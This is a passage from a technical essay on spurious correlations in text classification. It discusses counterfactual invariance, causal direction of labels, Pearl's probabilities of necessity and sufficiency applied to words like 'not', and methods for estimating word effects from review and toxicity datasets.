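The grammar also shows what balancing a dataset can achieve. Setting α to 0 removes the correlation between pizza and praise but does not affect "delicious". Negation is uninformative only if β+ equals β−, so that satisfied and dissatisfied customers use it equally often, which is at least imaginable. The adjective is uninformative only if β+ equals 1 − β−, which means that dissatisfied customers say "delicious" exactly as often as satisfied ones do. Eisenstein therefore recommends that people who clean datasets concentrate on features that correlate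 with the label but, according to a plausible causal model, have no effect on it, which in the grammar means only the dish.

### Domain knowledge and the case of "not"

Statistics can establish that a feature correlates with the label, but not that it has no causal effect on the label. Eisenstein's main conclusion is that spuriousness cannot be usefully defined without knowledge of the language and the task. He doubts that anyone could write a complete causal model of a language, so he suggests partial ones. One might consist only of the claim that actors' names do not affect whether a film review is favourable.

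Some researchers now get this knowledge from a language model. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads training texts without their labels and lists patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task. A separate component then edits texts to test those patterns. The wording of the instruction determines whether some disputed features are listed. For example, a score such as "8/10" is not logically necessary for a favourable review, so a model that followed the instruction literally would list it along with "Spielberg".

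Whether an identity word has a causal effect on the label depends on whether "the label" means the one a moderator recorded or the one the comment deserves. A fair moderator would give "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man" the same label. A prejudiced moderator might not, and then the word "gay" would have a causal effect on the recorded label. Anyone who applied counterfactual invariance to the recorded labels would wrongly conclude that the word is legitimate evidence of toxicity, so the criterion has to be applied to the label the comment deserves.

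Eisenstein admits that negation is a problem for both criteria. His grammar treats the verb "wasn't" and the adjective "delicious" in the same way. Either can correlate with the label, and changing either reverses the label. Yet "delicious" expresses approval, while "wasn't" only reverses the meaning of what follows, and research on artifacts began partly because classifiers were treating negation as a sign of contradiction. The data could be balanced so that negation predicts nothing, but the same could be done for "delicious", and neither criterion gives a reason to choose one over the other.

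Eisenstein suggests that the reason might come from looking at many tasks at once and preferring each feature to be directly informative about only a few labels. "Delicious" would keep its link to opinions about food, while "not", which occurs in texts of every kind, would lose most of its links. He does not test this idea, and it would require deciding which tasks to include.

### Whether the text or the label came first

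In the pizza grammar the text determines the label, as with a moderator's verdict on a comment, but star ratings plausibly work the other way round. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) offer the rule of thumb that when someone produced the label from the text, or the text from the label, whichever came first is usually the cause. They classify review sentiment as a label that causes the text. In grammatical annotation the text causes the label, because linguists annotate sentences that already exist. For some tasks the causal direction depends on the dataset. If the label is the writer's intention, for example, the writer may have declared it before writing, or someone else may have inferred it from the text afterwards.

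Even a single review site may contain both kinds of data. Some people list the good and bad points of a restaurant and then settle on a rating, while others start with a strong feeling and write to justify it. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to separate the two groups. They assumed that a considered rating would be close to the average sentiment of all the sentences in the review, and that a quick rating would be close to the average of the most intense sentence and the last. This draws on the "peak-end rule", a finding in psychology about how people remember experiences. By this measure, the text came first in 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 39% of 9,696 app reviews. The evidence is weak, because nobody asked the reviewers how they wrote, and a meaningless measure could also split the reviews roughly in half. But it is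 reasonable to doubt that all reviews were written in the same order.

The order matters because the definition of a spurious feature given above fails when the label comes first. Editing a review does not change its stars, so the label is invariant to "brilliant" as well as to "Spielberg", and every word that predicts it would count as spurious. Eisenstein notes that one can instead ask whether the feature would have been different if the label had been different. Spielberg would still have directed the film if the reviewer had disliked it, but the reviewer would have written "dreadful" instead of "brilliant" and "2/10" instead of "8/10", so the score is legitimate evidence about the stars.

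### Testing a classifier without edited texts

Editing texts and comparing a classifier's predictions tests its invariance directly, but good edits are hard to produce in bulk. Veitch and colleagues instead looked for conditions they could check on ordinary data. They found that the right condition depends on the direction of causation, and illustrated this with two prediction tasks.

In the task where the label causes the text, a classifier predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the film's genre should not influence the prediction. Suppose that 75 of 100 drama reviews are favourable, but only 25 of 100 comedy reviews are. A classifier that ignores genre and correctly labels 90% of favourable reviews and 90% of unfavourable ones will call 70 drama reviews and 30 comedy reviews favourable. Its predictions correlate with genre because the true ratings do. Among reviews with the same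 true label, however, its error rate is the same for both genres. The prediction must therefore be independent of genre *given the label*, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where f(X) is the prediction, Z the genre and Y the label.

In the other task, the text causes the label. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the classifier should predict their votes without being influenced by whether the review is favourable. Suppose that products with devoted fans attract both favourable reviews and generous voters, and that half of the reviews of each kind are detailed. The votes might look like this:

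| Reviews | Detailed and voted helpful | Brief and voted helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 favourable | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 unfavourable | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A classifier that relies only on detail will predict "helpful" for 50 reviews in each row. Its predictions are independent of whether the review is favourable, without conditioning on the label, so the condition is f(X) ⊥ Z. The condition from the star-rating task fails here because, among the reviews that readers voted helpful, the classifier identifies 50 of the 75 favourable ones and all 25 of the unfavourable ones. Training it to equalise those two rates would make it less invariant.

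Knowing the direction isn't always enough, because the reason for the correlation also matters. In the helpfulness votes example, the fans are a confounder. If the correlation came instead from how someone selected reviews for the dataset, the right condition would again be independence given the label, provided that the correlation is what Veitch and colleagues call *purely spurious*. A correlation is purely spurious if, given Z and the parts of the text that Z does not affect, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label.

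Many correlations do not meet this requirement. "Hilarious" is praise in a review of a comedy but probably mockery in a review of a tragedy, so whether a reviewer writes it depends on both the genre and the reviewer's opinion. A classifier that is strictly invariant to genre must ignore the word, because the reviewer could have chosen a different word for a different genre. It therefore loses real evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

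Fawkes and Evans show that in nearly all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are those that use nothing Z affects. If Z affects everything in the text, only a predictor that always gives the same answer is invariant. People can disagree about how much Z affects. Feder and colleagues consider rewriting an American text as a British one. "Colors" becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether you think the country shapes what people write about or only how they spell.

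Every invariant classifier satisfies the relevant condition, but a classifier can satisfy it without being invariant. Suppose that an identity word is distributed at random across comments and that a classifier flags 10% of comments whether or not they contain it. The classifier may flag the same comments either way, or it may flag one set when the word is present and a completely different set when it is absent. By Fawkes and Evans's formula, changing the word could then alter the result for up to 20% of comments, or for all of them if the classifier flagged half. Feder and colleagues report that training classifiers to satisfy the conditions nevertheless makes them more invariant in practice, and more accurate on data that differ from the training data.

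### Whether non-causal correlations are the fragile ones

Schwartz and Stanovsky define "ingenuine" and "ungeneralizable" correlations separately. Eisenstein argues that the two definitions mostly cover the same correlations, because a correlation that doesn't reflect a causal effect is unlikely to hold in a different setting.

His argument relies on a hypothesis called *sparse mechanism shift*. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) treats any set of data as the product of separate mechanisms, each of which generates one variable from its causes. The hypothesis is that a small change in setting usually alters only a few of these mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) presents a method that recovers causal structure from such changes, but its guarantee assumes the hypothesis and so is not evidence for it.

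In the pizza grammar, for example, suppose that a classifier is trained in a town where α = 0.5 and then used in one where people prefer sushi and α = −0.5. Only 25% of pizza reviews in the second town are positive. A classifier that relied on the dish would fall from 75% accuracy to 25%, while one that used the verb and the adjective together would be right every time in both towns, as long as "delicious" was still praise.

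This protects the combination of verb and adjective, but not the correlation between "delicious" and the positive label. A classifier that relied on the adjective alone would be right 80% of the time with β+ = 0.9 and β− = 0.7, but only 50% of the time if both fell to 0.5. The probabilities of using negation are frequencies, as α is, and Eisenstein expects frequencies to vary between settings more than the meanings of words do. A feature that affects the label can therefore have a fragile correlation with it. Such fragility was one of the original reasons for wanting competency problems.

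Whether a word is positive or negative can also change over time and between communities. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, estimated that over 5% of English words with a positive or negative sense had switched completely from one to the other in the past 150 years. Most developers can ignore change that slow, but the paper also reported drastic differences between 250 Reddit communities, and a classifier trained on one forum can be used on another right away. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, likewise treat words that are positive in one domain and negative in another as a major problem for classifiers that rely on lists of sentiment words. For example, "unpredictable" is good in a thriller but bad in a car's brakes.

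A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the mechanism has not changed, because readers everywhere understand that unpredictability is good in a plot but bad in brakes, and the topic is one of the causes of the label. This seems right for "unpredictable", but it helps only if the classifier can identify the topic, which a one-line review may not mention. The reply also doesn't cover words whose meaning has changed over time, since that does change the mechanism.

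In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested causal features outside text, on 16 prediction tasks that used tables of data about people, such as predicting who has diabetes. They trained some models on all the available features and others only on those that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking but not high blood pressure, which is more plausibly a result of the disease. The models with all the features were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original setting and in new ones. Nastl and Hardt say that this does not contradict the theory, under which causal features are only guaranteed to limit the loss of accuracy when other features shift by arbitrarily large amounts. The shifts in their data were presumably smaller.

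Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks in which causal features had done worst. Many features classified as causal had changed their relation to the outcome between settings, while many of the others had hardly changed at all. They suspect misclassified features or unmeasured confounders. Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome

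y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the new setting, the model with all the features won, and when s became −1, the model with only x won. The equation calculates y from r, so it models a relationship that changes and not really one without a cause, but it does show how large a change has to be. If x and r are independent and r averages zero, the error from keeping r grows with (1 − s)², and the error from dropping it grows with s². The two are equal at s = 1/2. Dropping the non-causal features therefore pays only if their relation to the outcome loses more than half its strength.

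Tables about people may be a poor guide to text, because a health survey omits most causes of diabetes, whereas a comment contains nearly everything a moderator uses to judge it. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) tested the premise on text, using noise to replace the words outside the passages that people had marked as the reasons for a label. If these unmarked words carry mostly fragile correlations, a classifier should do worse on familiar data without them but better elsewhere. In one comparison, accuracy fell by about 10% on familiar data and rose by 1.5% on data from elsewhere, as predicted. In another, it fell by 6.2% on familiar data and by 2.3% to 5.5% elsewhere, so some of what that classifier had learned from the unmarked words was useful in the new settings too.

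## Necessary features and sufficient features

A single exception violates strict counterfactual invariance. Film titles hardly ever affect whether a review is favourable, but Joshi and colleagues mention the sentence "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", in which a different title could turn praise into an insult. The label is therefore not strictly invariant to "Titanic", just as it is not invariant to "not", although changing "not" reverses a sentence's meaning much more often. Distinguishing the two words requires considering how often changing each one would change the label.

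### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Joshi and colleagues take their measures from general work on cause and effect. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, separates two questions about a harmful exposure. A court wants to know whether a particular victim would have lived without it, while a health official wants to know how many healthy people would die if exposed.

Let X be 1 if the cause is present and Y be 1 if the effect occurs. Y₁ is the value that Y would take with the cause present, and Y₀ the value it would take with the cause absent. Pearl defines three quantities:

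- The *probability of necessity*, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), is the chance that removing the cause would have prevented the effect, among cases that have both.
- The *probability of sufficiency*, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the effect, among cases that have neither.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), is the share of all cases in which the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

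The probability of necessity (PN) can be far higher than the probability of sufficiency (PS). Pearl adapts figures on children in southern Utah exposed to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If the groups were otherwise comparable and high exposure never prevented a death, PN is about 0.375 and PS about 0.00016. This means that more than a third of the high-exposure children who died would have lived with low exposure, but high exposure would have killed fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the low-exposure children who survived.

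PS can also be higher than PN. In another of Pearl's examples, two accurate riflemen shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Neither shot is necessary, because the other would have killed him, so for each shot PN is 0 and PS is 1. Reviews contain the same redundancy. If a review ends "The movie is brilliant. I loved every minute", deleting either sentence leaves it positive.

### From causes to words

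Joshi and colleagues treat a feature as the cause and the correct label as the effect. They define both probabilities first for a single text, with everything except the feature held fixed:

PN(x_i, y | x_−i) = p(Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y = y)

PS(x_i, y | x_−i) = p(Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y ≠ y)

Here x_i is the feature, such as the word "not", x_−i is the rest of the text, and Y(…) is the label the text would have after the change in brackets. Averaging over texts gives one PN and one PS for each feature and label. The averaging matters because a feature's effect on the label varies between texts. For example, "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts "The woman was happy" with or without "not", because "angrily" is enough.

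The *spuriousness* of a feature for a label is 1 − PS. The idea comes from *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021). Wang and Jordan wanted a program that condenses images or texts into a few features to pick useful ones. They use PS to measure whether a feature is non-spurious. A dog's face is enough to make a picture count as a picture of a dog, but grass is not, even if dogs often stand on it. They use PN to detect redundant features, such as four legs when the dog's face is already recorded. Joshi and colleagues also use PS to test for spuriousness, but they use PN to divide the spurious features into irrelevant and necessary ones.

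| | Low PS (spurious) | High PS (not spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low PN** | "Titanic" in a film review (irrelevant) | "The movie is brilliant" in a review full of other praise |
| **High PN** | "not" in a hypothesis; high word overlap between premise and hypothesis (necessary) | "The movie is brilliant" as the only opinion in a review |

"Titanic" has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of practically zero. The same is true of "Spielberg", and of an identity word such as "gay" if the comment is labeled correctly and doesn't use the word as an insult. Joshi and colleagues illustrate "not" with the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary for the label in this example.

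"The movie is brilliant" is their example of a sufficient feature, because adding it to a neutral review would probably make the review positive. For a negative review, they claim only that the sentence would raise the sentiment score, which is weaker because PS counts changes of label. When a dataset has only two labels, every review without the positive label is negative, and adding one positive sentence to a page of complaints won't change its label. In such a dataset, the PS of "The movie is brilliant" could be well below 1.

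All of this assumes that the text determines the label. Wang and Jordan state this assumption explicitly, supposing that annotators look at each item and label what they see. If the labels are star ratings, editing a review can't change its label, so PN and PS are 0 for both "8/10" and "brilliant".

Y must also be the correct label, not a classifier's prediction. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) estimate PNS from a network's own output by switching off one element of its internal representation at a time. They then retrain the last layer to favour elements with a high PNS. But switching off an element that encodes "Spielberg" will change the prediction of any network that relies on "Spielberg", so a high PNS can reflect reliance on a spurious feature just as easily as a real cause. Zhou and Zhu also give extra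 weight to training examples that the network misclassified, which should reduce some of this reliance. They describe spurious features as having no causal connection to the label, but their first example is negation, which can change the correct label.

### Word overlap and the choice of replacements

It is harder than it looks to decide whether high word overlap is a necessary feature. Joshi and colleagues start with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". They then replace one shared word at a time.

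| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor | entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor | neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | entailment |

Three of the four replacements change the label. A randomly chosen word is much more likely to change the meaning than to preserve it, so they conclude that overlap has a high PN for entailment. Overlap is not sufficient for entailment, because "The doctor paid the actor" also uses only words from the premise and does not follow from it. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) reports 727 MultiNLI examples that combine overlap with a label other than entailment.

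The first conclusion has a problem, because the amount of overlap can't explain why the labels of the edited hypotheses differ. All four share exactly four of their five words with the premise, yet three are neutral and one is an entailment. The meaning of the new word changed the label. The PN of overlap would be 0 if one allowed only replacements that preserve the meaning, such as "an" for "the", and close to 1 if one allowed only replacements that alter it. By the same reasoning, one could call overlap an irrelevant feature that happens to decrease whenever someone changes the content of a hypothesis.

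The difficulty affects every feature with more than one alternative. Pearl considers only actions that set a variable to a definite value. He excludes instructions like "set it to this or that" because they complicate the probabilities, which rules out "set this word to anything except 'not'". Joshi and colleagues make the instruction definite by drawing a random word that fits the context, so PN depends on the distribution they draw from. In "The differential will not grow", replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, while replacing it with "never" preserves it. If "never" comes up in 30% of the draws and every other draw removes the contradiction, PN is 0.7.

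PN depends more strongly on how replacements are drawn when the feature is a score. A reader who counts 5 or less as unfavourable would label the review "Saw it on Friday. 8/10" positive. Six of the ten other whole-number scores from 0 to 10 would change that label, so PN is 0.6 if all ten are equally likely to be drawn. If the draws instead follow the scores reviewers usually give, and nine in ten of those are 6 or higher, PN falls to 0.1 for the same review and reader.

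The choice of replacement matters less for negation, because most words that fit in place of "not" change the meaning. In a small trial with 20 examples, Joshi and colleagues used replacements from a language model and estimated the probability of necessity (PN) at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation.

### Two routes from a word to a label

A feature can have a PN and PS of 0 and still predict the label well. To show how, Joshi and colleagues draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. At the top is C, a common cause of all the words in a text, such as the person who wrote it. Arrows run from C to each word, and from the words to the label. A word can then be correlated with the label by either of two routes:

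- **Through the common cause.** Famous films tend to get good reviews, so "Titanic" often appears in the same review as "great", and "great" affects the label. No arrow runs from "Titanic" to the label.
- **Through the word's own effect.** An arrow runs from "not" to the label, because negating an adjective changes the sentiment.

They regard only the correlation through the common cause as clearly spurious, since human readers also rely on negation. Elsewhere in the paper they write that if PN and PS are both zero, every label is equally likely given the feature. Their own "Titanic" example shows that this requires a further condition, namely that no common cause links the feature to the label. (The labels must also be equally common overall.)

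In inference data, "not" is correlated with contradiction for two reasons. First, negation can itself change the label. An algorithm makes contradictions for *LawngNLI* (2022), an inference dataset with long premises, by adding negation to an entailed hypothesis or removing it, and either edit turns entailment into contradiction. Second, Gururangan and colleagues suspect that crowd workers take the shortcut of negating the premise to contradict it. Entailments with negation are correspondingly rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* reports a 2020 count for one MultiNLI training set, in which only 1,521 of 206,175 examples were entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

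The routes are connected, since writers choose "not" because it works. In one project, people edited inference examples to change their labels. Among hypotheses with negation words, 52% were contradictions before the editing and 66% were afterwards. The meaning of "not" hadn't changed, so the increase came from how the editors chose to use it.

How strongly a feature correlates with the label is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects the label. In Eisenstein's grammar, for example, negation could be uncorrelated with the label and still reverse it in every case.

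### Testing the definitions on four phrases

Joshi and colleagues say that "not" has a high PN and a low PS. The calculation below does not appear in their paper, but it uses only their definitions. Imagine a dataset of four equally common reviews:

| Without "not" | Label | With "not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | not good | negative |
| bad | negative | not bad | positive |

The PN of "not" for the negative label depends on the reviews that have both the word and the label. The only such review is "not good". Removing "not" leaves "good", which is positive, so PN = 1.

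PS is computed from the reviews that have neither "not" nor a negative label. Again there is only one, "good". Adding "not" gives "not good", which is negative, so PS = 1 and the spuriousness of "not" is 0. Under the formal definition, "not" is therefore a sound feature for predicting the negative label.

But putting "not" in front of every adjective makes only half of the reviews negative, since "not bad" is positive. PS does not reflect this because it leaves out texts that are already negative, including "bad", the one that "not" turns positive.

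The paper writes out the averaging only for PN and says that PS works similarly. Averaging PS over all contexts would not change the result, because with "bad" as the adjective every text without "not" is already negative, which leaves PS undefined there. The paper's explanation also restricts PS to positive reviews, since it describes the PS of "not" as the probability that adding the word would make a positive review negative. For the positive label, adding "not" turns "bad" into "not bad", so PS is again 1. "Not" is therefore formally sufficient for both labels, which is not what "sufficient" ordinarily means.

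Pearl discusses a bet with the same structure. You guess the result of a fair coin toss and win a dollar if you are right. Betting on heads has a PN of 1 and a PS of 1 for winning, yet you win only half the time. If you bet on tails and lost, the coin must have come up heads, so betting on heads would have won. In the reviews, "not" corresponds to the bet and the adjective to the coin. If a review has neither "not" nor the negative label, its adjective must be "good".

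Labelled data would not reveal any of this. Half of the reviews with "not" are negative, as are half of those without it, and the same would be true of a film title inserted into reviews at random. Pearl makes the point with a bookmaker who ignores your bet and lets the coin alone decide whether you win. The frequencies of winning stay the same, but PN and PS drop to 0.

### What "not sufficient" could mean

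When Joshi and colleagues call "not" insufficient, they seem to mean that it doesn't settle the label by itself. Co-author He He explains it that way in her slides. Given the premise "I love dogs", the hypothesis "I don't love dogs" is a contradiction, but "I don't love cats" is neutral, even though both contain the same negation.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) turns this idea into a measure for classifiers. A feature is sufficient if the output cannot change while that feature is fixed and everything else varies. Suppose a classifier labels all four reviews correctly. Keeping "not" and replacing "good" with "bad" changes its output, so "not" is insufficient. Removing "not" also changes the output, so "not" is necessary. This is the conclusion Joshi and colleagues wanted.

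*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) instead defines PS as the share of inputs with the feature that get the label, and PN as the share of inputs with the label that have the feature. Both values are then 1/2 for "not" in the four reviews, so the two sets of definitions give different values even on a dataset this small.

One can see what each quantity detects by starting with equal numbers of "good" and "bad" and adding different features to half of each. The label of interest is again the negative one.

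| Added feature | PN | PS | PNS | Share negative if every review had the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a film title | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "overall, I hated it" | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

PS distinguishes the film title from the other two features but is the same for "not" as for "overall, I hated it", which does guarantee the label. The last column distinguishes "overall, I hated it" from "not" but is the same for "not" and the film title. PN and the last column together distinguish all three. "Necessary but not sufficient" therefore makes sense if it means that PN is high and that setting the feature doesn't guarantee the label.

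PS matches the ordinary meaning of "sufficient" whenever adding the feature can never remove the label, a condition Pearl calls monotonicity. Under this condition, if PS is 1, adding the feature gives the label to texts that lack it, and texts that already have the label keep it. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, give pointed ears as a necessary but insufficient feature of cats, because foxes have them too. Pointed ears never stop an animal from being a cat, so the two meanings agree. Negation violates monotonicity whenever it is applied to a word like "bad". Yang and colleagues rely on monotonicity to calculate PNS from ordinary data, as the label's frequency with the feature minus its frequency without it. For "not" in the four reviews, this formula would give 0 instead of the true value of 1/2.

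The claim about "not" is more plausible with three labels. Hypotheses that lack "not" and aren't contradictions then include neutral ones, such as "I love cats" after "I love dogs", which stays neutral when negated. If entailments and neutral pairs are equally common, and negation turns entailments into contradictions but leaves neutral pairs neutral, the PS of "not" for contradiction is 1/2. The PS is probably also low in long film reviews, because adding one "not" rarely reverses a whole review. The place of "not" in the two-by-two table is therefore reasonable for real data, but a low PS doesn't measure how much the effect of "not" depends on context.

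The four reviews are also relevant to an artificial task that Joshi and colleagues built to represent necessary spurious features. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers. The label is 1 if exactly one of two statements is true: the first two numbers are identical, or the number 2 appears in the sequence. The feature is the presence of a 2, and they note that its PN is high because removing it reverses the label. But adding a 2 also reverses the label, as long as the edit doesn't change the first two numbers. PS is therefore 1, so the feature is not spurious by their definition.

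This does not undermine their observation that networks kept encoding the 2 even when it was uncorrelated with the label, but it does limit how that observation can be interpreted. In their comparison task, the 2 had no effect, so its PN and PS were both 0. Because both quantities changed between the tasks, the comparison can't show what a low PS does when PN is high.

### Spurious features that a classifier needs

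Taken literally, the definition counts a feature as spurious whenever its PS is below 1. A feature is then sound only if it produces its label in every context, and hardly any feature does. Even "The movie is brilliant" doesn't guarantee a positive label, because the sentence could continue "for anyone who enjoys watching paint dry". Joshi and colleagues admit that the definition may be too strict, because context can arguably alter the effect of any feature, which would make all features spurious. Gardner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different argument.

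Their practical solution is to treat features with a high PS as non-spurious, but they don't say how high it has to be. A fixed threshold would be of limited use anyway, because a feature's PS also depends on the texts in the dataset. For example, adding "The movie is brilliant" will change the label of most lukewarm one-line reviews but few long, angry ones.

The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful than the score, because it determines how to test a classifier. An irrelevant feature such as "Titanic" can be tested for invariance, by changing it and checking that the prediction stays the same. Changing "not" should change the prediction, so the same test would penalise a good classifier. The test for "not" has to keep the word and change its context, but the new context may be unfamiliar to the classifier. HANS, for example, contains pairs with complete word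 overlap but no entailment, and many of them depend on grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice. RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, got 56.2% of these pairs right, compared with 93.6% of MultiNLI's own non-entailment pairs with more than 80% overlap. Some of its errors on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar rather than from relying on overlap.

For necessary features, Joshi and colleagues object only to a classifier that ignores the rest of the text, for example by predicting a negative label whenever it finds "not". They say this can happen because the training data contains "not" mainly in negative examples, or because the classifier never learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation. The second problem can occur even when "not" and the label are uncorrelated in the training data.

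## Finding out which words affect the label

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) both depend on unobserved labels, such as the label a review of a Spielberg film would have if "Spielberg" were replaced with "Kevin". Writing and labelling these altered versions is feasible for a few dozen texts but not for every word in a large dataset, so researchers have tried to estimate the effects of words from existing texts.

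They usually estimate the *average treatment effect* (ATE), a term from medical trials. Here the treatment is the presence of a word. Let Y₁ be the label a text would have with the word and Y₀ the label it would have without it, where 1 means positive and 0 means negative. The ATE is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ over all texts. If adding "excellent" to 100 reviews would make 40 negative reviews positive and leave the other 60 unchanged, its ATE is 0.4. A word can have large effects on individual texts and still have an ATE of 0, because the effects can cancel out. For example, adding "not" reverses both "good" and "bad", so if the two are equally common, the ATE of "not" is 0.

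Because of confounders, comparing reviews that contain a word with reviews that don't is not enough to find its ATE. Researchers therefore compare texts with similar contexts, where the context is everything in the text except the word. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, make the two assumptions this requires:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among texts with the same context, whether the word appears is unrelated to Y₁ and Y₀.
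- *Overlap*: every context has some chance of occurring with the word and some chance of occurring without it.

It is hard to satisfy both conditions. Unconfoundedness is most plausible if the context includes all the rest of the text, but then almost every context occurs only once and there is nothing to compare it with. Some contexts also nearly determine the word. In a film review, the word after "Steven" is often "Spielberg" and almost never "refreshing".

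Unconfoundedness also fails when the label came before the text. A review with "8/10" and a similar one with "2/10" probably come from reviewers who disagreed, so their star ratings differ. Comparing the two reviews would produce a large estimated effect for the score, although editing the digits would not change either star rating. The labels in the Kindle data are star ratings, so an ATE estimated from them measures how well a word separates favourable from unfavourable reviews with similar contexts.

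### Matching sentences with similar contexts

Wang and Culotta searched their datasets for sentences that could stand in for the missing versions. For each sentence containing a word w, they took the five words on either side of w and used BERT, a neural network trained on ordinary text, to turn this context into a list of numbers. They then found the sentence without w that had the most similar context, and calculated

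τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*),

where the sum runs over the N sentences s that contain w, s* is the match for s, and each label y is 1 or −1.

One positive sentence contains "it's refreshing to see a movie that", and its match is a negative sentence containing "it's rare to see a movie that". This pair adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum for "refreshing". Another positive sentence contains "smoothly under the direction of spielberg", and its match, which contains "it works under the direction of kevin", is also positive, so this pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg".

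The formula averages only over sentences that contain the word, so its result may differ from the average over all texts. The short context used for matching is a bigger weakness. "It's rare to see a movie that" could begin a compliment or a complaint, and the rest of the sentence, which the matching ignores, may have made the label negative.

Wang and Culotta had people label some of the words most strongly correlated with each class as spurious or genuine, then trained a second classifier to sort words into these two groups. Its inputs included the ATE, versions of the ATE that favoured close matches, several measures of how similar the matches were, and the word's weight in the original text classifier.

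The table shows this word classifier's AUC, which is the chance that it rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. The last row is for a classifier trained on words from the other dataset for the same task.

| | Film reviews | Kindle reviews | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words labelled spurious | 90 | 119 | 40 | 72 |
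| Words labelled genuine | 174 | 100 | 73 | 45 |
| AUC, same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| AUC, other dataset | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but the task was hard because every candidate word was strongly correlated with a label. Using words from the other dataset improved the score in two cases and lowered it in two. The largest drop was for toxic comments, although the paper's text attributes the drop to tweets.

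The average similarity of the matches was a better clue than the ATE, with a weight of 1.3 compared to 0.8 in the word classifier for film reviews. This may be because people often express praise and blame in stock phrases, which are easy to match, while names and topics appear in more specific contexts. If so, the classifier partly learned where opinion words tend to occur. That would help it transfer from book reviews to film reviews, but it is not evidence that the words affect the label. The method also made mistakes on genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

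Wang and Culotta then removed words from the text classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested it separately on a majority group, in which the spurious correlations point to the correct label, and a minority group, in which they point to the wrong one. For example, a negative sentence containing "spielberg" belongs to the minority group. Performance on the minority group rose by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for Kindle reviews, while performance on the majority group fell by about 20% for both. Overall performance gradually fell because the majority group was larger.

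### Redundant causes

In "a great, wonderful film", the words "great" and "wonderful" are redundant in the same way as the shots of Pearl's two riflemen. Each word has almost no effect on the label when the other is present.

Cheng and colleagues measured this redundancy in the Kindle data. For each positive word, they counted how many more positive than negative words the rest of the sentence contained. For negative words, they counted the reverse.

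| Surplus of other words with the same sentiment | Average ATE of positive words | Average ATE of negative words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

A better estimate of the ATE would not solve this problem, because a word's effect really is smaller when other words support the same label. Discarding every word whose ATE falls below some threshold may therefore remove meaningful words. But even with a surplus of three, the average for positive words was 0.239, well above the value near 0 expected for "Spielberg". Redundancy is most likely to cause mistakes with mild words that usually appear beside stronger ones.

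### Ranking words by PN and PS

Cheng and colleagues propose ranking words by PN and PS instead. To estimate these from ordinary data, they assume monotonicity, which means that a word can push the label in only one direction. For a given context, let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it. For a positive word, their formulas simplify to

PN = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and PS = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

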